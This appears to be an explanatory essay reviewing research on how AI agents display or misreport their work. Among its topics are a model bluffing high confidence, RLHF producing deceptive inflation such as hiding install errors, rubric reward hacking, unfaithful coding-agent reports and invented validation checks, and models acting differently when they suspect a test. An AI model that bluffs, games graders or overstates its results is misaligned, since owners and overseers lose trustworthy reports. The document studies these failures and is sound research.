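An agent with a better reputation for honesty can therefore get away with more bluffing. The people who followed a robot that had just got lost are an extreme example of users who keep trusting an agent after it fails. An agent with such forgiving users would have little reason to report its doubts.

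The researchers then put a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's place. They told it that it was strategic and gave it its fee rules and true chance of success. Over about 4,000 trials, it reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones.

Reports like these are weak evidence. If half the tasks are easy, then by Bayes' rule a confident report raises the chance that a task is easy from 50% to 64%. The agent's chance of success is then just under 60%, so a user who knew these rates would do the task without the agent. If the reports were honest, the same user would delegate every easy task.

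The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. When the best strategy was to bluff on every hard task, it bluffed 72% of the time. It seems to have underestimated how readily the user would delegate and how secure its reputation was.

Arghal and colleagues also gave the model real maths questions without telling it its chance of success. They compared its answers inside the game with its answers to the same questions outside the game.

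| | Outside the game | Inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Questions answered correctly | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Correct when confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. But nearly two-thirds of that increase came from the model getting more questions wrong, and the researchers couldn't establish why. The model's confidence also became less informative, which is a clearer sign of a problem. On average, it was 28.5 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong outside the game, but only 13.9 points more confident inside it.

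Arghal and colleagues combined the model's behaviour in the first experiment with a simulated user. They estimate that a user who believed the reports would lose 68% of what they could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. About 71% of that loss would remain even if the user knew how the agent bluffed, because the reports no longer contained the information the user needed.

These experiments show what one model does when its instructions describe it as strategic and reward it for winning work. They don't show how often agents behave this way in ordinary use. The results also vary with the wording of the prompt, and under other prompts the model bluffed on as many as 86% of hard tasks. The welfare estimate assumes that the agent always bluffs in the second round, which the researchers did not test.

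In this game, a long log is no better evidence than a confident report if the agent can produce one just as easily for a bad repair. A reproducible test is more useful because the owner can run it and learn something about the repair before relying on it.

### A small loss now for trust later

There is a reasonable argument for giving up some task value at the start of a working relationship. Suppose the agent gives up one point on each of its first five repairs to provide evidence that the owner can check. This convinces the owner to recheck 10% of its quiet repairs instead of 50%. Each later repair is then worth 96.4 − 0.1c instead of 98 − 0.5c.

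If a recheck uses up 10 points, the owner gains 2.4 points on every later repair and recovers the five lost points after three repairs. If a recheck uses up only 2 points, the owner loses 0.8 points on every later repair, because rechecking was worth doing, even though the evidence was true and the agent is as reliable as it seemed. Giving up points to build trust that reduces checking is only worthwhile when checking uses up more points than it saves by catching errors.

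Trust that the agent hasn't earned is harder to correct, because an owner who checks less also learns less. Suppose one agent makes four errors per 100 quiet repairs and another makes five per 100 visible repairs. An owner who rechecks half of the quiet repairs finds, on average, two errors for every 100 repairs made. An owner who rechecks a tenth of the visible repairs finds one for every 200. If the owner counts only the errors found, the second agent looks four times as reliable even though it makes more mistakes.

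Dividing the errors by the number of rechecks removes that illusion, but a one-point difference is still hard to detect. An owner would need to recheck roughly 6,700 repairs of each kind to reliably distinguish a 95% success rate from a 96% one. Few owners will ever recheck that many, so an agent that accepts a success rate one point lower to look careful is unlikely to lose its reputation for it.

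Larger differences in accuracy are easier to detect. An owner can recheck a fixed share of repairs, chosen at random regardless of how good the logs look. In 50 rechecks, an agent that is right 80% of the time would average about ten errors, while one that is right 95% of the time would average two or three.

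## Training that rewards looking good

An owner who is too impressed by long logs misjudges one agent's repairs. If a developer trains an agent on such people's judgments, the agent learns to write long logs.

Many developers train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human evaluators compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when the evaluators see only part of the agent's work.

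### True return and apparent return

Lang and colleagues model an agent's run as a sequence of states, such as a computer before and after the agent installs a program. Each state has a reward, which represents how much the evaluator values it. The true return of a run is the sum of its rewards.

The evaluator can't see the states, only signs of them such as lines in a log. Several runs can leave the same log, so the evaluator has to form a belief about which one happened. The apparent return is what the run then seems to be worth:

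*apparent return = the sum, over all runs that might have happened, of belief in the run × its true return*

RLHF usually assumes that people are more likely to choose the better of two runs the further apart the runs are in value:

*chance of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (return of A − return of B)))*

Here β measures how consistent the evaluator is. When β is 1, an evaluator who values A one point more than B chooses A 73% of the time. A reward model can infer the one-point difference from the 73%, and with enough comparisons it can recover every difference in return. Those differences are enough for an agent to find the best policy, or rule for choosing its actions.

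Evaluators who see only logs compare the returns that runs appear to earn, so the reward model learns differences in apparent return. The agent then learns the policy whose runs look best on average.

The evaluator can misjudge a run in either direction:

*overestimation error = apparent return − true return, or 0 if that is negative*

*underestimation error = true return − apparent return, or 0 if that is negative*

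Averaging these over all the runs a policy produces gives the errors for the policy.

### Two ways to look better

Lang and colleagues compare the policy that training produces with the policy that is truly best.

- The trained policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower and its average true return is also lower.
- It shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher and its average apparent return is also higher.

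Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and leave 45 for planning what to do next. If the student instead spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser learns more about it, but they have no time left to plan.

Neither definition depends on what the agent intends, so an agent can come to meet either one by trial and error, because certain behaviour got better ratings.

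The main theorem concerns a trained policy that looks best but is not actually best. It assumes that a given state always produces the same observation, and that the policy that is actually best does not also look best. Under those conditions, the trained policy must show overjustification, deceptive inflation or both.

The proof is short. One of the two errors is always zero, so for every run:

*overestimation error − underestimation error = apparent return − true return*

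The same equation holds for a policy's averages. The trained policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the truly best policy, so the right-hand side is larger. The left-hand side must be larger too, so the trained policy has a higher overestimation error or a lower underestimation error. A higher overestimation error combined with the higher apparent return is deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimation error combined with the lower true return is overjustification.

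Lang and colleagues show that RLHF leads to a policy that looks best to evaluators if comparisons are unlimited, evaluators follow the formula above exactly, and the developer treats them as if they saw everything. The evaluators' beliefs can be arbitrarily irrational, but they must not adjust to the policy the agent actually follows. An evaluator who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would be right on average, and the problem would disappear.

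The rest of the proof doesn't depend on RLHF. It applies whenever someone replaces an agent with one that looks better but is worse, as an owner might by switching to a coding agent with longer logs. Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, similarly told Filan (2024), in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, that he expects the trade-off wherever a robot maximises what a human believes about its results. But the theorem gives no minimum size for the loss, so it could be trivial.

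### A quiet installation

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. It can skip NumPy, install it quietly so that the log records only errors, or install it with a detailed log.

A successful installation is worth 5 points and a failed one −1. The evaluator would rather not read the detailed log, so a success that comes with one is worth only 4. Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time. The quiet installation is then truly worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1, or 2 points. The detailed one is worth 1.5, and skipping is worth 0. (Python's own reward is the same in every case, so these figures leave it out.)

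The log doesn't mention NumPy whether the agent quietly succeeds with it or skips it, so an evaluator has to guess which happened. If the evaluator gives quiet success a 10% chance, such a log seems to be worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points.

| | True return | Apparent return, 10% belief in quiet success | Apparent return, 90% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet installation | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
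| Skip NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

With 10% belief, training selects the detailed log. This is overjustification, because the agent gives up half a point of true return to stop the evaluator from underestimating it by 2.25 points on average. With 90% belief, training selects skipping the installation. This is deceptive inflation, because the evaluator credits the agent with 4.5 points for an installation it never attempted.

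The switch happens at 30% belief. Training never favors the quiet installation at any level of belief, because skipping it leaves the same log as a quiet success and never produces an error message. So making the evaluator more trusting or more suspicious can't fix this case.

Skipping NumPy at 90% belief also counts as overjustification under the formal definition, because it lowers both the underestimation error and the true return. The quiet installation had a small underestimation error of 0.25, which falls to zero when the agent installs nothing. The formal term is broader than its name suggests, since people wouldn't ordinarily call this justifying one's work.

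Lang and colleagues trained agents on choices from a simulated evaluator, varying the evaluator's belief and how much it disliked the detailed log. The agents switched where the theory predicted, except in four cases where they kept the detailed log when they should have skipped NumPy.

### Hidden error messages

The companion example works the other way round. The agent has installed the drivers for an Nvidia chip and can then install CUDA, the software for running calculations on it. The log always records a successful installation. It also records a failure, unless the agent uses a setting that discards error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either skipped it or hid a failure.

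Suppose a success is worth 10 points, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6, and half of all attempts to install CUDA succeed. Showing any errors is actually worth 2.5 points on average, and hiding them is worth 2. But if a log doesn't mention CUDA, an evaluator who thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure scores it −3, which is better than the −5 for a visible failure. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 3.5 points, so training reinforces it.

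The evaluator's suspicion can help here. If the evaluator believes that more than five in six silent logs mean a hidden failure, a silent log looks worse than a visible error message, and training selects the installation that leaves errors showing.

The same suspicion does harm when the installation isn't worth attempting. If only 10% of attempts succeed, an open attempt is worth −3.5 on average, so the agent should skip it. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values a silent log at −5.4, so training rewards the open attempt instead. The agent then loses 3.5 points on average, which is far more than a slight loss, and the only benefit is that the evaluator can see it isn't hiding anything.

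The billing example can illustrate both problems. Suppose evaluators see the log but never learn whether the repair worked, and they think repairs are right 98% of the time when the log is long and 90% when it is short. Training then selects for repairs with long logs, although those with short logs are in fact right slightly more often.

| | True return | Apparent return | Average underestimation | Average overestimation |
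|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet option | 96 | 90 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| Visible option | 95 | 98 | 1.9 | 4.9 |

Evaluators undervalue the agent's good repairs less than before, but they also overvalue its bad repairs more. Even if they correctly rated repairs with long logs at 95%, the overestimation would average 4.75, because they would still be more confident in the bad repairs than they were with short logs.

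### Allowing for what evaluators can't see

A developer who knew what evaluators see and believe could correct for it. Emmons gives the example of people whose screen swaps red and blue. If they say they prefer blue, a developer who knows about the screen can work out that they prefer red.

In the NumPy case, if evaluators value an unexplained log at 0.5 points, and the developer knows that they give quiet success a 10% probability and that skipping is worth nothing, then a quiet success must be worth 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 points.

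Lang and colleagues tried this on four cases, again with a simulated evaluator:

| | Ordinary training | Training that allows for the limited view | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy, 10% belief in quiet success | Detailed log | Quiet installation | Quiet installation |
| NumPy, 90% belief in quiet success | Skip | Quiet installation | Quiet installation |
| CUDA, attempts usually fail | Open installation | Skip | Skip |
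| CUDA, half of attempts succeed | Hide errors | Hide errors | Open installation |

Ordinary training never found the best policy, while the adjusted training found it in three of the four cases. It failed in the fourth because a successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent was discarding errors. The reward model can therefore learn only the average value of the two kinds of success from evaluators' choices. If evaluators think both kinds are equally likely, their choices fit a value of 10 for each, but they fit equally well with 0 for a success where the agent wasn't discarding errors and 20 for one where it was. A reward model that learns values close to the second pair will teach the agent to hide errors. The other CUDA case has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck.

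These results show that the idea can work, but not that it is ready to use, because the adjusted training was given the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs. Real evaluators' beliefs are unknown and vary from person to person. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors about those beliefs cause only small errors about the returns, as long as there is no ambiguity of the CUDA kind. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends the theory by replacing the exact model with one that only has to be flexible enough to represent the evaluator's beliefs.

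As a more practical remedy, Emmons also suggests building tools that let people check what an agent did on their computer. If the evaluator could look up whether NumPy was installed, the quiet installation would get the credit it deserves.

### When the information is worth having

One objection is that people often want an agent to show its work. Filan told Emmons that he would like a robot to take pains to keep him informed, particularly if he was worried about it going wrong or was designing the next version. Emmons largely agreed. He sees overjustification as a trade-off between being informed and getting the best result, which people accept in order to be cautious, rather than as a new danger. He also called it a hopeful force, since the same training that gives an agent a reason to hide its failures gives it a reason to reveal its successes.

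In theory, the definition already allows for this. Overjustification requires a lower true return, and the true return is supposed to include everything the evaluator values. If the adviser might catch a serious mistake by going through last week's work, spending the full hour on it could be the better use of the meeting, in which case it isn't overjustification.

In practice, a developer can easily leave the value of information out. Suppose that a user who knows NumPy is installed avoids some checking, and that this is worth v points. The detailed log provides that knowledge in the half of cases where the installation succeeds, so it adds 0.5v on average and loses 0.5. It is therefore the right choice whenever v is more than 1. (In the terms used for the billing repair, it has the lower task value and the higher total value.)

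However, ordinary training doesn't weigh v against the points lost by including the log. With 10% belief in quiet success, training favors the detailed log as long as it takes less than 3 points off a successful installation. Just below that limit, the agent would give up about 1.5 of the 2 points that a quiet installation is worth, even if the information were useless to the user. So the objection is right that some overjustification is worthwhile, but training on appearances doesn't ensure that the agent provides the right amount.

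Filan also compared overjustification to costly signalling, as in Spence's model of education. Emmons pointed out that Spence's workers pay for their own education, whereas an agent trained on ratings gets a better rating for its display while the human gets the worse result. The loss therefore doesn't deter a careless agent. In the example, the detailed NumPy log is informative only because an agent can't produce it without installing NumPy.

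How much an agent displays also depends on how much evaluators suspect it, and the right level of suspicion is hard to find. Filan observed that an agent will constantly prove its innocence if evaluators expect deception, but may deceive them if they don't. Emmons said evaluators could in principle choose their beliefs strategically to get better behaviour. That would work in the CUDA example when half of attempts succeed, but not in the NumPy example.

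### What automated evaluators reward

Developers now often use reward models and AI judges (language models that grade other models' answers) in place of people. If these graders give higher scores to answers that are longer or look more thorough, training will produce more such answers, even if human evaluators would not have preferred them.

The evidence on length is mixed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. For each problem, they compared a wrong answer with two right ones, a concise one averaging 171 words and a padded one averaging 477. Padding affected all five models. The oldest type did no better than chance with the concise answers but often chose the right answer when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Their developers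 had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five AI judges and found that most favoured the longer answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. But when the shorter answer was incomplete, all five chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, so some judges can evidently tell filler from substance. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that every judge it tested preferred the longer of two spoken answers that people had rated equally. But such ties made up only about a fifth of the data, and the bias barely affected how the judges ranked the competing systems.

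Apparent thoroughness may be a bigger problem than length. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) finds that models judging two answers about an image tend to favor the more informative one, even when it is wrong. The judges were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was misleading in about a third of cases, but only slightly more often than chance when it was misleading in half.

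Reward models also give higher scores to answers that sound confident. When Fein and colleagues added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, the models' accuracy at picking them fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models scored a confident wrong answer above a hesitant one. An agent trained on such scores would learn to leave out its doubts, even though those doubts are often the most useful thing it could show an owner.

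Judges that grade whole agent runs see something closer to the billing log. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes runs in which an agent explains its plan and politely confirms a booking that failed. A judge that relies on the agent's account passes these runs. *BabelJudge* (2026) includes a test of whether judges prefer runs with extra steps that add nothing.

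### Training against a checklist

A grader's preference for thoroughness matters most once a model is trained on that grader's scores. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer medical and scientific questions. A grader checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question, and the model earned reward for each criterion the grader marked as met. A panel of three stronger models then checked the grader's marks.

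Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the credit the model had just started to get was rejected by the whole panel. With a weak grader, the share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The most common mistake was to give credit when a criterion asked for two things and the answer contained only one.

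A better grader solved only part of the problem. Even after training with the strong grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The judges without the rubric were also AI models, so they could have been biased. But a bias towards length would have favoured the trained model, since Mahmoud and colleagues link its gains in completeness to longer answers with more claims.

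This is probably because most criteria measure whether something is present. If a rubric gives a point for mentioning a side effect and deducts nothing for three invented ones, it rewards listing as many side effects as possible. A rubric that gave the billing agent a point for each test in its log would likewise reward it for logging more tests.

A model can even learn to say that it has met the rubric. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model in training increasingly said that its answers satisfied the criteria when the derivation or explanation was missing. The researchers identified such answers by their wording and had them graded again, telling the grader not to reward the claim alone. Their average score fell from 0.83 to 0.40.

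### Remedies that move the problem

The simplest remedy for a preference for length is to subtract points for it. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, did this while training a small language model:

*adjusted reward = reward model's score − λ × number of tokens ÷ 100*

With λ set to 4, a 200-token answer loses 8 points. The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the model also began to express too much confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended questions fell. Neither happened when λ was zero, so the penalty was responsible. The reward model still had other biases, and once longer answers no longer earned more reward, the model learned to exploit one of those instead. Penalizing a coding agent for long logs might similarly lead to short logs that overstate how sure the agent is.

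Developers can easily miss this because they usually check a remedy on a fixed set of answers, and the check may not apply to the different answers that the trained model writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set can reliably distinguish a bias that has gone from one that has moved. They also reviewed 30 published remedies and found that none was published with enough evidence to tell which had happened. They recommend examining the answers a model produces after training, and measuring confidence and flattery as well as length and correctness.

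Fein and colleagues changed the reward model by removing a direction in its internal activity that separates padded answers from concise ones. This reduced the bias both in models that favored padding and in models that penalized it, without noticeably harming their general accuracy. A similar correction reduced the bias against hesitant answers, but the method worked less well on flattery. The two papers share several authors, and the other paper's warning applies to this method too. If only one bias is removed, training may still exploit another.

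Other remedies give the judge better evidence. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics* uses a small set of agent runs with known outcomes to rewrite the judge's instructions until it stops passing failed runs that read well. The judge can then assess new runs without knowing their outcomes. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites earlier work in which a judge that could inspect an agent's intermediate work did better than one that couldn't. It also cites evidence that AI judges struggle to catch false claims of completion, so a developer training a coding agent should run the repaired program before giving any credit for the log.

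## Whether language models do the work they display

The billing agent runs the tests in its log, even if they aren't the most useful ones. Language models' accounts of their own work are often less accurate. A model may keep writing out its reasoning after it has settled on an answer. It may do real work but describe the result more favourably than the record supports, or it may report a check it never made.

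### Reasoning after the answer is settled

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its final answer but keeps writing without revealing this. They studied two models whose internal activity outsiders can inspect, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Both models answered two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. The easier set mostly tests recall, and the harder set has graduate-level science questions that take several steps.

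At many points in each chain of thought, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe, which is a small program trained to read the model's internal activity, estimated the probability of each option.
- The researchers cut the reasoning short and made the same model choose an option immediately.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and either named the answer it pointed to or replied that it was too early to tell.

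All three try to predict the answer the model will give, whether or not it is correct. If the probe can predict it long before the reader can, the text lags behind the model's internal state.

Boppana and colleagues measure performativity by taking the rate at which the reader's accuracy rises over the course of the reasoning and subtracting the rate at which the probe's accuracy rises. If the reader's accuracy climbs steadily from 35% to 95% over a response and the probe's from 85% to 95%, the measure is 0.6 minus 0.1, or 0.5. If both rise at the same rate, it is 0.

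| | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the easier questions, R1 wrote much of the text leading up to its answer after the probe could read that answer from the model's internal activity. On the harder ones, the answer emerged in the text and the internal activity at about the same pace. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS. Smaller versions of R1 also showed a smaller gap on the easier questions, probably because those questions were harder for them.

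In one example, the probe predicted R1's answer to a question about the term "New World Order" with more than 90% confidence before R1 had written a word. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

If a probe can detect when a model has settled on an answer, a developer can use it to stop the model there. Boppana and colleagues report that this saves up to 80% of the text on easier questions and 30% on harder ones, with similar accuracy. Their detailed results for R1 show savings of 68% and 50% at settings that keep 97% of the original accuracy. At those settings, a model that would have answered 90 of 100 questions correctly gets about 87 right. The probe may have misidentified some answers, and some of the reasoning that seemed redundant may have been correcting mistakes. A three-point loss would be larger than the one-point loss in the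 billing repair.

There is also evidence that some of the visible hesitation is genuine. Boppana and colleagues had the reader mark every step where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. These steps were less common in responses where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher from start to finish, which happened in 215 of 522 responses to easier questions. They made up 2.0% of the steps in those responses and 4.5% in the others. In a question about the programming language Python, R1 first favoured an answer that fitted an older version. It then identified the version the question asked about, and the text and the probe's reading changed at about the same time.

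Backtracking is some evidence of real uncertainty, but not as much as the paper's abstract suggests. Confident responses had such steps at nearly half the rate of the others, although Boppana and colleagues write in the abstract that the steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. It is also unclear whether the steps come before or after those shifts. On the easier questions, R1 tended to reconsider after its internal confidence had shifted, but this was not the case on the harder ones. With GPT-OSS, the written change tended to come first. These patterns varied with how the researchers defined a shift and how many steps they looked ahead.

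Boppana and colleagues attribute the extra text to the way developers train reasoning models, mainly by rewarding correct answers. That gives a model little reason to be brief or to announce its conclusion early. Calling the text "performative" here does not mean that the model wishes to impress anyone. A confident model may also be checking its answer, as a person might re-add a column of figures. If the probe's confidence never changes, nobody can tell from that response alone whether the check would have caught an error.

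### Reports that overstate the result

A coding agent usually finishes with a report, which may be all the owner reads. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares such reports with records of what the agents did, taken from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Yang and colleagues call a claim unfaithful if the record contradicts it or cannot fully support it.

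They picked 500 sessions at random to see how common such claims are, and took one report from each where they could. This left 435 reports about work the agent had done. One researcher annotated the reports and another verified the annotations. Of these reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

The figure may not hold for coding agents in general, because the developers had chosen to log their sessions and worked in public repositories, and sessions they abandoned may be missing. The researchers also did not count claims they couldn't confirm or refute from the record, so they may have missed some false ones.

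Yang and colleagues used a separate sample to study what kinds of claims go wrong. They started from 1,221 passages that Tang and colleagues had marked as inaccurate self-reports, and kept cases where the user had challenged the agent and the agent had then admitted the problem. They could classify 339 claims:

| Problem | Share of disputed claims |
|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% |
| Misreported what the agent did, counted or found | 13.3% |
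| Gave an unsupported or incorrect technical explanation | 12.4% |
| Credited evidence or work to the wrong source, object or version | 8.3% |

Some claims had more than one problem. Overstated success may be less dominant in ordinary reports, because a user who tries a failed repair will notice straight away but may never discover that the explanation of a successful repair was wrong. The 69.3% therefore shouldn't be applied to the 37.24% of sampled reports that contained an unfaithful claim.

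In many of these cases the agent had done real, visible work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project, so the change the user was waiting for never arrived. Another tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it would run in. The test took 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next try.

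Both agents could have shown an owner a true log of successful tests, but they claimed more in their reports than they had tested. In the billing case, an agent might truthfully log that it recalculated one invoice correctly, then report that billing was fixed when discounted invoices were still wrong.

Users took an average of 4.29 further turns (median 3) to sort out a disputed claim. The recorded time averaged 12.71 minutes (median 5.57), which includes the agent's responses and commands but not the user's reading or thinking. But some of that time was spent finishing the job, such as uploading the changes to the right place, which would have been necessary even if the agent had reported honestly.

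Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. Some of that was probably annoyance that the software still didn't work. An honest report of failure might have annoyed them too, though it would have saved them from finding out for themselves.

### Catching overstatement automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to pick out the claims in a report and compare each one with the record. Its instructions draw on the kinds of problems in the table above. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports.

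| | Unfaithful claims found | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| Simple request | 59.7% | 78.8% |

These percentages imply that about 480 of the claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector caught roughly 420 of them and raised about 40 false alarms, while the simple request caught about 290 and raised about 80. FaithDetector's macro-F1, a combined score for faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the simple request.

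FaithDetector, for example, flagged a claim that a list had "infinite scroll" when users actually had to press a button to load more items. It could also be too strict, as when it flagged a claim that an installation had created a certain file because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards, although a successful installation normally creates it. Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations may share the detector's errors, which would make these scores too high.

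An agent can often avoid the problem by reporting exactly what it tested. The plugin agent could have written that the plugin started with a stand-in for the real program, which the agent had not yet tried. The extra sentence would not have made the plugin any less likely to work.

### Checks that never happened

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on building or improving other AI agents to meet a customer's written requirements. The researchers compared 61 of the coding agents' final reports with the recorded actions, the delivered files and the feedback the agents had received. The records contradicted six of the 42 reports on building an agent from scratch and three of the 19 on improving an existing one.

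| Final report | Number | Contradicted by the records |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed completion | 40 | 9 |
| Admitted partial completion or failure | 21 | 0 |

In four of the nine, the coding agent claimed that its code worked or that it had verified the code, though it had never run the final version. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its final program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. It may have gotten that result from an earlier version and then made one more edit.

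Qwen3.6's report is harder to excuse. It described a web-research agent as complete and validated and said all its citations resolved, even though one round earlier a grader had scored both practice cases 5 out of 100 and reported no matching citations.

Nine out of 61 is about 15%, well below Yang and colleagues' 37%, but the two groups used different standards. Wang and colleagues counted a report against an agent only if the records contradicted it, not just because the agent's product later failed on new cases. Yang and colleagues also counted claims that went beyond the evidence.

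An admission of failure seems to be good evidence that a report is accurate. None of the 21 reports with an admission was contradicted, while nine of the 40 confident ones were. If the nine contradicted reports had been spread at random among all 61, the chance that all of them would be confident ones was less than 2%. Part of the explanation may be that reports with an admission make fewer claims that could be wrong. Still, an owner has more reason to recheck a report of complete success than one in which the agent admits it didn't finish something.

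The appearance of the code was a poor guide to whether it worked. A judge that read each new agent's source code without running it gave an average of 44.2 out of 100 to agents that later scored zero in use, and 45.8 to those that scored above zero. (These averages leave out Qwen3.6, which did worst on both measures.)

Telling agents to test more did not clearly help either. Agents told to invent extra cases and run their product on them averaged 48.9 instead of 39.2 on one task, and 31.2 instead of 29.6 on another. But each average covers only three attempts, and both differences are within the usual variation between attempts.

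### An invented validation step

AI systems that carry out whole research projects also report checks they never made. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 800 runs by eight such systems. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared how two historical texts treated heredity and environment. As a robustness check, it claimed to have catalogued 30 remarks about environment in one text and 14 claims about heredity in the other.

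The system's code contained no such catalogue. It contained 10 features of one kind and 11 of the other, and the system had assigned their scores itself. Robustness came up in the log only while the system was drafting the report. The system also claimed to have worked from the full texts, although its downloads had been cut off partway. An AI judge gave the run full marks on every dimension because the judge never compared the report with the code.

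The researchers chose this single case as an illustration. To measure how common such problems are, they used a more thorough AI judge that could open a run's files and execute its code. It found that the code differed from the described method in 72.1% of runs, and that 60.5% contained claims it couldn't trace to anything the system had run. Invented results were less common, ranging from 3 runs in 100 for the two best systems to 36 in 100 for the worst.

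In 50 runs that experts also labelled, the experts found 85% of the problems this judge identified. But Fei and colleagues don't report this figure separately for each kind of problem, so the individual percentages could be fairly inaccurate.

Similar behaviour has appeared in other tests. In *gwBenchmarks* (2026), a set of tasks on gravitational waves, two agents checked their models on only 20 and 64 samples respectively, instead of the whole validation set. Another submitted placeholder models with the error figures written into the code. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes numbers that an agent never produced from real numbers that it reports for the wrong experiment. The invented catalogue is an example of the first kind of error, and GPT-5.6 Sol's claim about its final program may be closer to the second.

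Benchmark designers have begun to guard against judges that accept whatever they read. *ARE-bench* (2026) tests its judge on a fabricated piece of work that looks complete, which should score clearly below real attempts. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) gives an agent separate credit for reaching the right conclusion and for basing it on evidence obtained in that run, so the judge has to read the log as well as the report. A judge that read both might have noticed that the catalogue was missing.

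### What developers report about newer models

Developers publish system cards, which describe how a new model behaved in testing. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work for Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. If the test is fair, that is a very large improvement. The 4.6% can't be compared with Yang and colleagues' 37.24% because the tasks and standards differ.

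The same card also describes problems in everyday use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises the card's account of 886 internal sessions with Mythos 5, including some where the model skipped checks that needed almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. The card dates from June 2026, and Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models.

Test results may not carry over to ordinary use if a model can tell that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for the later Mythos 5.2. In 43% of that model's behavioural audit transcripts, its internal activity suggested that it took the situation for a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which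 direction. A model might write more careful reports when it suspects a test, so its rate of dishonest summaries could be higher in ordinary use than in testing.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

### Mistake, habit or intent

A false report can have several causes. The agent may have lost track of which version it tested. It may have learned to end every job with a confident summary because training can reward such summaries. Or it may have information that the work is unfinished and report that it is finished to win approval. Yang and colleagues compared reports with records, as did Wang and colleagues. This comparison can show that a claim is wrong, but usually not why the agent made it.

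Some of the evidence counts against deliberate concealment. In 82.5% of Fei and colleagues' runs, the system identified a serious flaw when it reviewed its own work, then delivered its conclusion unchanged. One system compared a simple forecasting model with a neural network and wrote in its review that the network was almost certainly broken, making the main finding "uninterpretable". It still opened its abstract with the simple model's 22.4% advantage. A system trying to hide the flaw probably wouldn't have explained it in the same report.

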